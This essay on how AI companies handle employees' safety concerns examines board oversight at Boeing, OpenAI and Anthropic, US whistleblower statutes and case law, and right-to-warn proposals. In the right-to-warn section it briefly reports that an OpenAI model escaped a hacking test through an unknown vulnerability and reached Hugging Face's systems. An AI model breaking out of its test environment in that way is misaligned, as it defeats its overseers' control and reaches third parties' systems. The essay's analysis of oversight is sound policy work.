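Since Anthropic's shares began trading publicly on November 19, 2026, Section 301 has given its employees a legal route to independent directors if they doubt the company's revenue figures, but not if they doubt a biological-weapons test. California requires large AI developers to share anonymous safety reports with their directors, but only once a quarter.

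### The Boeing directors

Two Boeing 737 Max crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Shareholders sued the directors in Delaware, where Boeing is incorporated, for failing to oversee safety. Such suits are hard to win because shareholders have to show that directors either made no real effort to set up a system for learning about major risks, or had one and consciously ignored its warnings.

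The Delaware Court of Chancery let most of the case against Boeing's directors proceed in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (2021). According to The D&O Diary (2021), the court found that shareholders had adequately alleged both that the board had no mechanisms for overseeing safety before the first crash and that it ignored red flags afterward. No board committee was responsible for aircraft safety. The board set no regular time to discuss it and did not require managers to report on it, so directors heard about safety when managers chose to raise it. Internal safety complaints had no established path to the board. The court dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to the law firm Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

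The judge had to assume at this stage that the shareholders' factual allegations were true, and the case never reached trial. The directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid to Boeing. The company also agreed to add a director with safety experience and to create an ombudsperson's office for employees who do work on behalf of the FAA.

One episode suggests that access to directors is not enough. Ed Pierson, a former senior manager at the 737 factory, told Congress that he wrote to Boeing's chief executive in December 2018 and to its board in February 2019, asking them to act on production problems. The board had no procedure that required anyone to investigate the problems he reported. A second 737 MAX crashed the next month. Investigators mainly blamed flight-control software for both crashes, so acting on his letter might not have prevented the second.

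The ruling also gives directors a selfish reason to keep records. The law firm Weil (2021) quotes the judge, who thought it reasonable to infer that helpful information missing from the company's documents "does not exist". A director who receives a dated report about a shortened test and does nothing may later have to explain why in court. Keeping such reports from directors would also be risky, because the first failure the Boeing shareholders alleged was having no system for hearing about safety.

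Boeing's directors created a safety committee in August 2019, more than four years before a fuselage panel blew out of a 737 Max in flight in January 2024. A committee can receive safety information, but the FAA's expert panel found that many employees' concerns never got into Boeing's safety system.

### What OpenAI's senior staff told its directors

OpenAI's board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, after hearing from senior staff in private. The board governed the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its first duty was to the nonprofit's mission of making AI benefit humanity. Three of the six directors were company executives (Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever), and the other three (Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner) worked elsewhere.

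In a 2025 deposition for a lawsuit by OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk, Sutskever said the outside directors had asked him for evidence and he had sent them a 52-page memo. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most of the screenshots in the memo came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Toner has said that executives who spoke to the board also gave it documents and described Altman's behavior as psychological abuse.

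Some of the directors' worries were about model releases. Toner has said that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey reported that Altman had told Murati that the legal department saw no need for a joint OpenAI and Microsoft safety board to review GPT-4 Turbo, and that the company's top lawyer did not know where Altman had got that idea. She also reported that one director, while leaving a board meeting, learned from an employee that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint safety board's approval. Altman had not mentioned the test in the meeting. The director heard about it by chance, which suggests that employees had no direct line to the board.

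Even people at the top of the company were afraid to take concerns to the board openly. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing e-mail because he feared a leak. He did not show it to Altman, the chief executive, because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but waited until most directors were not obviously Altman's friends, a moment a less senior employee could not have recognized.

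### Why Altman returned, and what changed

The four directors who voted to remove Altman announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave almost no examples. They told Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, only just beforehand. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave, including Sutskever, one of the four directors, and Microsoft had offered them jobs. Many employees also stood to lose a chance to sell their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that Altman was back in four days and that most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

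Another reason for the employees' support, according to Toner, is that many believed the company would collapse unless Altman returned, and some feared retaliation if they did not back him. Signing a public letter is weak evidence of what an employee thinks when the company's leader is likely to come back. But more than 90 percent of the staff signed, and most of them very likely wanted him back.

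The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review the events. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. The reviewers concluded that the old board had acted within its powers, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. They attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. They also criticized the directors for acting quickly, without fully investigating or giving Altman a chance to respond.

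Toner and McCauley reject the idea that safety was irrelevant. In a 2024 article, they argued the episode showed that a company like OpenAI could not reliably govern itself. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the new board, replied that the review had found no safety concerns behind the decision. The two accounts are easier to reconcile than either side suggests, because the directors may have lost trust in Altman partly over what he told them about safety procedures, without thinking any particular model was dangerous. Nobody outside the company can settle this without the full report.

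Sutskever's testimony supports the reviewers' view of the process. He said the removal was rushed, the board was inexperienced, and he had relied on secondhand information he had not checked with the people concerned. The directors had strong allegations but no investigator and no findings to show 770 worried employees.

After the review, OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and added board committees. The hotline would have helped the employee in the corridor, but it would probably not have changed the outcome in November 2023, because Sutskever and Murati already had the directors' full attention. The board needed a way to check what they said, and a remedy less drastic than firing the chief executive.

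### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member, and replaced it that September with an independent committee that did not include him. The new committee reviews safety evaluations for major models and can delay a release until the company addresses the committee's concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments that the committee would stay with the nonprofit and keep the power to halt a release.

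Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chaired the committee at that time. He sat on the nonprofit's board and was an observer on the company's. The other members were D'Angelo, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and Paul Nakasone, a retired general. Every nonprofit director except Kolter, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so the two boards were not very separate.

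Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the committee in September 2026. His *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) put the overall risk of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over three. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also wrote that outsiders should judge the company by results they can verify. A director with his views and training would understand at once why the 130 missing tasks mattered.

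He would first have to hear about them. The committee learns about a release mainly from briefings by the company's leaders, so a summary that left out the missing tasks would mislead it as easily as anyone else. Employees also can't tell how willing the committee is to use its powers. Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press in 2025 whether it had ever stopped or changed a release.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

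Anthropic has placed its main safeguard above the board, with the people who choose most of the directors. Its *Form S-1* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust that can elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial interest in the company. An entity owned by the seven founders, who include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, has 50.1 percent of the votes on the remaining directors and on general shareholder matters.

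The Trust had four members and one vacancy in October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Neil Shah, who runs a health charity, chairs it. The others are Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The trustees choose their own successors, so executives cannot formally appoint them. But the vacancy arose because a trustee left in August to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). A trustee who might want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its leaders, even if the trustee owns no shares.

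The Trust cannot stop a launch the way OpenAI's committee can. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Wall Street Journal article carried by the Swiss magazine, described the Trust as able to block important decisions under undisclosed terms. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the later filing gives the Trust no authority over strategy or daily management, and that its influence comes mainly from choosing directors and giving advice. If the evaluator worked at Anthropic and persuaded every trustee, the trustees could advise the company to finish the test. If the company refused, they could replace directors, who could then overrule the executive, but this could hardly happen in ten days.

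The Trust has also gone without its board majority for a time. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), written under a pseudonym, examines the charter in force shortly before the listing. The Trust filled four of the seven board seats, but one of the four had been empty since May. That left three directors on each side, and the chief executive could normally break a tie. Until the Trust filled the seat, its directors could not outvote the others on a launch that he supported.

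Anthropic's employees decide by vote if the board's nominating committee refuses to approve the Trust's choice for one particular board seat, or the Trust's removal of that director without cause, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei sits on the nominating committee, as Reuters reported in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. The rule would protect the company from trustees who had lost touch with it. But an executive could also help send a dispute with the Trust to the staff, and in 2023 OpenAI's staff sided overwhelmingly with their chief executive.

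An employee with a safety concern may find the Anthropic board's safety and risk committee more useful. In October 2026, its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. The Trust had chosen both. Narasimhan will understand decisions to end clinical trials early, but he also has a large company to run.

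### When directors cannot or will not act

A committee of two busy people will always depend on others to tell it whether 70 tasks were enough. If its only expert advice comes from the launch team, a concern raised with the board ends up back with the executive. The committee therefore needs its own adviser, under contract and with access to the logs, before any concern arrives.

Directors may also prefer not to know about safety concerns, because they usually support the chief executive they appointed and some represent investors who want the launch to go ahead. Outside directors can also be removed, as happened at OpenAI, and no rule can make a board withstand pressure from the company's employees, investors and largest customer at once.

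The evaluator is asking for much less than OpenAI's senior staff did. The remaining tasks and the specialists' phase would take a little over two weeks, so finishing the test would delay the launch. Directors could order that delay without deciding whether anyone had lied, and could easily explain to the staff that the company had promised 200 tasks and run 70. If the board had agreed in advance to let one named director impose such a delay, it would not need to meet.

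## Whistleblower statutes and their record in hazardous industries

A board that delays a launch over an evaluator's concerns may not notice when an executive dismisses the evaluator three months later. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss somebody for any reason that no law forbids. Each whistleblower statute forbids retaliation for a protected disclosure, which is a report on certain subjects, by certain employees, to certain recipients. Congress has mostly passed these laws one industry at a time. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, investigates complaints under 25 of them.

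The statutes deal with the last of the five decision points, how the company treats the person who raised the concern. An employee who wins can get back her job and lost pay, but her claim does not stop the company from launching a product or restarting a reactor while it is pending.

### The steps of a retaliation claim

Suppose the evaluator worked at a nuclear plant. She tells her manager that colleagues skipped part of a test that the plant's license requires, and ten weeks later the company dismisses her. The nuclear industry's statute, section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA), gives her 180 days to complain to the Labor Department.

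Her report has to count as a protected disclosure. The nuclear statute covers an employee who tells her employer about an alleged violation of nuclear safety law, refuses to take part in one after pointing it out, or testifies about one. She does not have to prove that the violation occurred. But if she had said only that the test was poor, without connecting it to a legal requirement, the company could argue that the statute did not cover her.

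She must also show that the company knew about her report. An employee who reported anonymously may be unable to show this, although under the Labor Department's rules for financial whistleblowers, it is enough to prove that the employer suspected her of making the report.

An employee who was dismissed can easily show harm. The financial statute also lists demotion, suspension, threats and harassment as retaliation. An evaluator whose manager stops inviting her to meetings and gives her duller work has a harder case, because she has to persuade an investigator that her working conditions got worse.

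Finally, she has to connect the harm to the report. Few managers write down that they are dismissing someone for raising a problem, so employees usually rely on circumstantial evidence, such as a dismissal soon after the report or a good performance review just before it.

OSHA first checks that the complaint meets the minimum requirements. It then asks the employer for its side, lets the employee reply, and may interview witnesses, read documents and try to mediate, according to the law firm Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL's Administration of Whistleblower Protections*. The employer can defend itself by proving that it would have dismissed the employee anyway, for example because it was closing her department. If the employer proves this strongly enough at the outset, the nuclear statute forbids OSHA to investigate.

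If a whistleblower wins, the Labor Department must order the company to reinstate her with back pay. It can add compensation for other losses, and the company pays her legal costs if she asks. For an AI employee, much of the loss would be unvested stock, and the two sides could argue for a long time about what it would have been worth.

### Why the burden of proof matters

Most disputes about retaliation are about motive, and managers often have several motives. Suppose an executive dismisses an evaluator during a round of layoffs. She had missed a deadline in the spring, her team was shrinking, and her report had annoyed him. Even he may be unable to say afterwards how much each of these mattered.

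Under the traditional test, a dismissed whistleblower has to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. The nuclear, aviation and financial statutes require her to prove only that the report was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in her dismissal. If she does, the company has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her without the report.

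Clear and convincing evidence is a much higher standard than more likely than not. Courts do not attach a number to it, but for illustration this example uses 75 percent. Suppose a jury is 80 percent sure that a whistleblower's report played some part in her dismissal, and 65 percent sure that the company would have dismissed her anyway. Under the traditional test she loses, because the jury thinks there is only a 35 percent chance that she would have kept her job without the report. Under the contributing-factor test she wins, because she has to show only that the report more likely than not played a part, and the company's 65 percent falls short of the 75 percent it needs.

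Congress intended this result. It first adopted the test in 1989 for federal civil servants, who until then had to show that their whistleblowing was a "significant" or "predominant" reason for the action taken against them. The employer has the records and knows its own reasons, so it makes sense to require it to explain itself. However, some companies will lose cases even though they would have dismissed the person anyway. A company can reduce that risk by recording performance problems when they occur, and by having someone who does not know about the report choose which jobs to cut.

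### Murray v. UBS

Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, had a job rather like the evaluator's. Securities rules required him to certify that his reports on commercial mortgage securities were independent and reflected his own views. He said that two leaders of the bank's trading desk pressed him to make his reports support their business. He reported this to his supervisor in December 2011 and again in January 2012. The supervisor was sympathetic, but later told him to write what the business line wanted, and soon recommended cutting him from the staff. UBS fired him in February 2012, a few months after a very strong performance review. The bank said it was cutting costs after a $2 billion trading loss.

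Murray took his case to the Labor Department under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also protects employees of listed companies who report fraud. The department did not decide within 180 days, so the law let him move the case to federal court. At trial in December 2017, the jury asked whose influence on the decision to fire him counted, and whether that included someone who had contributed only by thinking "I'm not fighting for him". The judge told the jurors to consider whether anyone who knew about Murray's complaint had affected the decision in any way because of it. They found for Murray, and the court awarded him $903,300, which included $653,300 in back pay, according to the law firm Miller Nash.

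A federal appeals court threw out the verdict in 2022 because the judge had not required proof that UBS acted with "retaliatory intent". The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024). An employee has to show that the company treated him worse because of his report, but not that anyone felt hostile to him. Employers had objected that they would be liable for innocent decisions. The Court replied that the second half of the test protects them, since a company is not liable if it would have done the same to an otherwise identical employee who had not reported anything.

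The same standard applies well beyond banking. In *Supreme Court Reverses Second Circuit in Favor of Whistleblower Plaintiff* (2024), the law firm Morrison Foerster counted about a dozen other federal statutes that use it. The standard also helps employees whose bosses bear them no ill will. A supervisor who likes an evaluator but dismisses her because her reports cause trouble with an important team is still retaliating.

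Murray has gained little from the ruling. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2025), the Second Circuit threw out the verdict again. The trial judge had told the jury that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect in any way" the decision to fire him. Two of the three appeals judges held that the report must have helped cause the dismissal. If a company consults its lawyers before firing a whistleblower, for example, his report has affected how the company fired him but has not necessarily made the firing more likely. The third judge thought the instruction conveyed the right idea in ordinary language. She wrote that a reasonable juror would know that Murray was not suing over "the manner in which he was fired", as quoted by the Second Circuit Civil Rights Blog (2025).

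Ten other federal appeals courts have used the broader wording, although the Second Circuit pointed out that none of them was deciding what to tell a jury. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *Supreme Court Declines Bid to Revive UBS Whistleblower's Jury Award* (2025). Murray still had no final result almost 14 years after UBS fired him.

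### Four statutes compared

Aviation employees rely on the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21). Most other private-sector workers have only section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which is weaker.

| | Who is covered | What they may report, and to whom | Deadline to complain | Burden of proof | If the Labor Department is slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
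| Nuclear (section 211) | Staff of nuclear license holders and applicants, their contractors, the NRC and the Energy Department | Alleged violations of nuclear safety law, to the employer or in official proceedings | 180 days | Contributing factor, then clear and convincing evidence | Employee can go to court after a year |
| Aviation (AIR21) | Staff of airlines, aircraft manufacturers, and their contractors and suppliers | Alleged violations of aviation safety rules, to the employer or the federal government | 90 days | Same | No right to move to a trial court |
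| Financial (Sarbanes-Oxley) | Staff of listed companies and their contractors | What they reasonably believe is fraud or a securities violation, to a supervisor, a federal agency or Congress | 180 days | Same | Employee can go to court after 180 days |
| Workplace safety (section 11(c)) | Most private-sector employees | Dangers to workers, to the employer or the government | 30 days | Employee must show that she would otherwise not have been punished | Only the Labor Department can sue |

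The deadlines for filing a complaint start when the employer retaliates, not when the worker reports the hazard. Thirty days is very little time for someone who has just lost her job and may not know the law exists. The nuclear statute had the same limit until Congress extended it, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851*.

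The statutes also give employers some protection. The nuclear and aviation laws do not cover an employee who deliberately caused a safety violation without being told to. Under AIR21, an employer can recover only up to $1,000 in legal fees for a frivolous complaint.

When a nuclear or aviation employee reports a hazard and alleges retaliation, the industry's regulator normally investigates the hazard and OSHA investigates the retaliation. The nuclear statute bars the regulator from delaying action on a serious hazard because a retaliation case is pending. It also bars the regulator from treating an OSHA finding of no retaliation as evidence that the hazard isn't real.

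None of these laws fits the ten-day release case well. The nuclear and aviation statutes protect reports about broken rules, and they work tolerably because those industries have thousands of detailed rules, so a serious danger usually breaks one. An AI company that ran 70 of 200 tasks may have broken no rule. Section 11(c) concerns dangers to workers, not to the public. Sarbanes-Oxley could help if the company's shares are listed and the evaluator reasonably believes that the company deceived its shareholders about its testing, but it would be an awkward way to raise a concern about biological weapons. Newer laws and bills for AI employees are meant to cover such cases.

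### What happens to complaints

OSHA received 14,125 retaliation complaints in fiscal year 2025 and opened investigations into 3,352. Many of the rest were outside its jurisdiction. OSHA's latest published breakdown by statute ends in fiscal 2023. Because few people complain under the nuclear and aviation laws each year, six years of decisions are a more reliable guide than one.

| | New cases, fiscal 2023 | Cases decided, fiscal 2018–2023 | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to court |
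|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 13 | 159 | 1% | 27% | 57% | 11% | 4% |
| Aviation | 64 | 484 | 3% | 17% | 68% | 12% | 0% |
| Financial | 106 | 803 | 1% | 19% | 58% | 10% | 11% |
| Workplace safety | 2,309 | 12,957 | 1% | 27% | 54% | 19% | 0% |

In fiscal 2023, OSHA decided 3,649 whistleblower cases under all its statutes. It upheld 23 of them, or 0.6 percent. Another 24 percent ended in settlement, 59 percent in dismissal and 15 percent in withdrawal.

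The figure for upheld complaints understates employees' success. Employers that expect to lose have good reason to settle first, so the strongest cases tend to be left out of that figure. OSHA counts settlements as positive outcomes, which puts employees' success rate at roughly one in four or five. But its figures do not show how much employers paid, and the settlements may have ranged from restoring a career to paying a month's salary.

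The average open whistleblower case was 151 days old in fiscal 2025, down from 187 the year before, according to OSHA's budget request for fiscal 2027. Part of the drop came from special teams that cleared old files. The average covers only undecided cases, so it does not measure how long an employee will wait for a decision. It is still far above the 30 days that the nuclear statute allows for an investigation, or the 60 days in AIR21. OSHA warned that a large backlog could discourage workers from reporting hazards. Its whistleblower staff fell from 145 in 2023 to 114 in 2025.

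The same budget request proposed moving 38 of those 114 posts, and enforcement of every statute except section 11(c), to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. The move would take the nuclear, aviation and financial cases away from the investigators who know them, though OSHA argued that it would speed up the workplace safety cases.

OSHA's decision often doesn't end a case. Either side can ask for a hearing before a Labor Department judge, then appeal to the department's review board and finally to a federal court. The only detailed study of these stages is an old one by the GAO, Congress's auditing agency. It found that the judges took about nine months on average in fiscal 2007, while cases at the review board took from 30 days to more than five years.

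### Why a low success rate does not settle the question

These numbers leave out any retaliation the laws prevented, because it led to no complaint, so they are not enough to show that the laws don't work.

The success rate of retaliation complaints is a poor measure of how well a statute protects employees. Suppose 1,000 employees raise safety concerns, and managers would punish 200 of them without the statute but punish 60 with it. Thirty of the 60 have such clear evidence that their companies pay them before they file a complaint. The other 30 file complaints, and so do 70 people who lost their jobs for unrelated reasons but sincerely suspect retaliation. If OSHA upholds five of the 100 complaints, the success rate is 5 percent, even though the statute has protected 140 people. The rate could easily be the same if the statute had no effect and managers still punished all 200.

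The number of complaints is just as hard to interpret. New nuclear cases fell from 64 in fiscal 2013 (from OSHA's older tables) to 13 in fiscal 2023. This could be because nuclear companies treat employees better, because several plants have closed, or because employees no longer believe a complaint is worth the trouble.

In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness*, Wilde (2017) compared companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with OSHA under Sarbanes-Oxley to similar companies that faced no such complaint. After the complaints, the accused companies became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the difference lasted at least two years.

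OSHA dismisses most complaints of this kind, so a complaint can apparently change a company's behavior even if the employee loses. Perhaps lawyers and directors start asking questions once OSHA's letter arrives. But if employees complain when a company's accounting is at its worst, the accounting would probably improve somewhat anyway. The comparison companies reduce this problem but can't remove it. Better accounting also does little for the employee who lost her job.

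A low success rate can itself discourage employees who hear about it from reporting concerns. An evaluator who knows that OSHA upholds about one complaint in a hundred, but not how many managers the law has restrained from retaliating, may decide to keep quiet.

### John Barnett and the cost of delay

John Barnett worked for Boeing for about three decades and became a quality manager at its 787 Dreamliner factory in North Charleston, South Carolina. He said he warned his managers about metal shavings near wiring, defective parts that had gone missing, and emergency oxygen systems that failed in tests, and that they responded by harassing him and blocking his career. He filed a complaint under AIR21 in January 2017 and left the company that March. Boeing denied retaliating and said he had retired voluntarily, as he had long planned.

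The FAA fairly quickly confirmed part of his account of the hazards. The BBC later reported that a 2017 review had found that Boeing had lost track of at least 53 defective parts, and that the agency had ordered the company to correct the problem.

The retaliation case went much more slowly. OSHA took nearly four years to reject Barnett's complaint, although the statute sets a limit of 60 days. He asked for a hearing before a Labor Department judge, and the two sides spent the next three years on motions, documents and testimony. In March 2024, Barnett, 62, was found dead in his truck in Charleston, where he had gone to answer lawyers' questions. Police concluded that he had taken his own life. The hearing was due to begin that June, more than seven years after he had complained. His family sued Boeing, arguing that its treatment of him had led to his death, and the company settled in 2025.

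No judge ever decided whether Boeing had retaliated, so the case can't show that the statute wrongly failed Barnett, but it does show how delay harmed both sides. For seven years, Barnett had to keep going back over the worst period of his working life without knowing whether anyone in authority would believe him. Boeing, meanwhile, could not disprove the accusation against its managers. Witnesses change jobs and forget conversations in that time, which usually hurts whoever has the burden of proof.

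Barnett could not move his case to a trial court when the Labor Department was slow, as Murray did, because AIR21 gives employees no right to do so. Congress could add that right, with the 180-day limit that already applies in finance. The improvement would be modest, since Murray still waited more than five years for his trial. Reinstating the employee while the case continues would be a faster remedy. AIR21 allows this only after OSHA has found in the employee's favor, though an employer's objections do not suspend the order.

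A company can shorten the wait without any change in the law. It could promise to keep paying an employee who has raised a safety concern, and to let her stock keep vesting, until an outside arbitrator rules on her dismissal. At Millstone, the NRC's refusal to let the reactors restart forced managers to take retaliation seriously far sooner than one employee's claim could have.

### Who uncovers fraud, and what it costs them

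Researchers know much more about whistleblowers in finance than in safety, because fraud leads to lawsuits and published accounts that they can count. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) identified who first revealed each of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees revealed 17 percent of the cases that came to light through staff or outsiders, more than auditors (10 percent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (7 percent).

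In a sample of major frauds exposed at large companies, 82 percent of the cases with a named employee whistleblower involved that person saying the company had fired them, made them quit under duress or significantly changed their responsibilities. The figure relies largely on the whistleblowers' own accounts, and the sample excludes employees who told a manager about a problem and saw it fixed.

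The study also suggested that financial rewards lead more employees to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, a person who exposes fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. This mostly helps employees in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees revealed 41 percent of the health care frauds in the sample and 14 percent of those in other industries. Health care also differs from other industries in many other ways, so awards may explain only part of the gap.

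*Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) better isolates the effect of money by comparing lawsuits under the False Claims Act before and after decisions by federal appeals courts in different parts of the country. These decisions raised or lowered what a whistleblower could expect to gain. When the incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits, and the government investigated them for longer and joined a larger share of them. A larger share also ended in a settlement.

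The government joined a larger share of the cases, which suggests that awards did not bring the flood of worthless claims that critics fear from people hoping to get rich. The results do not show that awards reduce retaliation. A large payment can compensate someone for a lost career, but most people who report something receive no award.

### How far the findings apply to safety

Awards for exposing fraud are a share of the money the government recovers from the company or collects in fines. The evaluator would hope to prevent the harm, and if the company postpones a launch for two weeks, there is no fine to share.

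A 2015 law lets US regulators pay employees of carmakers and their suppliers 10 to 30 percent of the larger penalties that result from their reports about safety defects. In 2021, the regulator awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a former Hyundai engineer who had reported the company's handling of engine defects in 2016. So awards can work for safety if the company has broken a rule and a regulator can fine it heavily. But Kim waited five years for his award, and the cars were already on the road when he came forward.

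The finding that employees notice what auditors and regulators miss probably applies even more strongly to safety. An auditor can at least ask to see a company's bank statements, but almost nobody outside an AI company can see whether its evaluators finished a test.

The evidence on deterrence is harder to apply to AI safety. Researchers can tell whether a company became more honest about its profits because misstatements are eventually corrected in public, but a safety test that was cut short may never be corrected if nothing goes wrong. Safety disputes also involve more judgment. The evaluator and her colleague may honestly disagree about whether 70 tasks were enough, while two accountants will rarely disagree about whether a sale took place. An award of several million dollars might therefore tempt someone to present a technical disagreement as a cover-up.

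The retaliation findings probably apply reasonably well to AI companies, because managers have the same reasons to resent an employee who threatens a launch as one who threatens quarterly results. Losing a job may hurt more in AI, since the field has only a few leading employers.

### Why Digital Realty v. Somers sent employees outside

A law can also influence where employees take their concerns. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave financial whistleblowers stronger protection than Sarbanes-Oxley had. They could go directly to federal court, had at least six years to sue in most cases, and could recover double their lost pay. Lower courts disagreed about whether these protections covered people who had reported only inside their company.

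Paul Somers, a vice president at the property company Digital Realty, reported suspected violations of securities law to senior managers but not to the SEC, and the company fired him soon afterwards. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against him because Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the SEC. Somers had also missed the 180-day deadline for a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint, so he had no claim under either law.

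The company won, but many employers had reason to regret the ruling. A careful lawyer will now tell an employee to report to the SEC before she tells her manager, or at the same time. Otherwise the company could fire her before she reports to the SEC, and she would lose the better protection. Companies generally prefer to hear about a problem first, when they may still be able to fix it quietly, and many had spent heavily on internal hotlines for that reason.

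It is unclear how many people changed their behavior after the Court ruled in fiscal 2018. Tips to the SEC rose 18 percent that year, from 4,484 to 5,282, compared with 6 percent the year before, but they fell slightly in 2019, and large awards were attracting attention in the same period. Most award recipients had still tried to resolve the matter internally first, according to SEC figures that AIWI cites. Employees may not know what the statute says, or may trust their managers more than a lawyer would advise.

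An evaluator at a listed AI company who believed the company had deceived investors about its testing would be wise to write to the SEC and the board on the same day. The SEC report would give her the stronger protection, and the directors could still act before the launch. If Congress protected internal reports equally, she could give the company a few days to answer before involving the government.

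## Right-to-warn proposals and the laws for AI employees

Most US laws that protect private-sector whistleblowers cover only reports of illegal conduct, which leaves out many AI risks. The statute for federal civil servants is better because it protects those who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken the law.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) gives a recent example of the gap. An OpenAI model escaped from a test of its hacking abilities by exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It is unclear whether any law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned a government agency.

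### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on OpenAI's governance team, left the company in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it and to keep the promise secret. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, which was in effect pay they had already earned. Kokotajlo had nearly $2 million at stake, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and refused to sign.

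The news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. Altman said that he had not known about the clause and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Vox then published company documents, some with his signature, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released most of them from the promise not to criticize it.

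A clause like this can silence people even if the company never enforces it. A court might have thrown it out, but Kokotajlo would have had to risk most of his savings to find out. Whistleblower law offered him little because he was not reporting a crime and OpenAI had not dismissed him. The company backed down because of the publicity, which an employee cannot count on. Senator Chuck Grassley also wrote to Altman about the agreements, according to his office's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley later introduced the main federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

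### The right-to-warn letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know far more than the public about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work, and have little obligation to share it. Employees could tell the public, but broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

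1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to take concerns about risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let current and former employees raise concerns with the public as well as with those three recipients, as long as they protect trade secrets.
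4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The signatories accepted that employees should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily. They wrote that once a company has an adequate anonymous process, employees should try it before going public, but that until then employees should be free to warn the public directly.

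These are requests for voluntary promises, which executives can usually withdraw. A right to warn is independent of executives only if a law or binding contract supports it.

### The case for a right to warn, and the objections

In the ten-day release case, six people know that the team ran only 70 of 200 tasks. If all six have to stay silent, no regulator, customer or journalist will know to ask about the other 130. Legislators cannot list every dangerous practice in advance, because the technology changes faster than they can write rules, but a right to warn does not require such a list. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) presents protection for public warnings as an alternative to heavier regulation, because companies could innovate freely while insiders could warn the public if a danger appeared.

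I think the best argument for a right to warn is that it would also strengthen internal channels. An executive who knows that the evaluator may lawfully take her concerns elsewhere has a reason to answer them properly, even if he dislikes her and her report.

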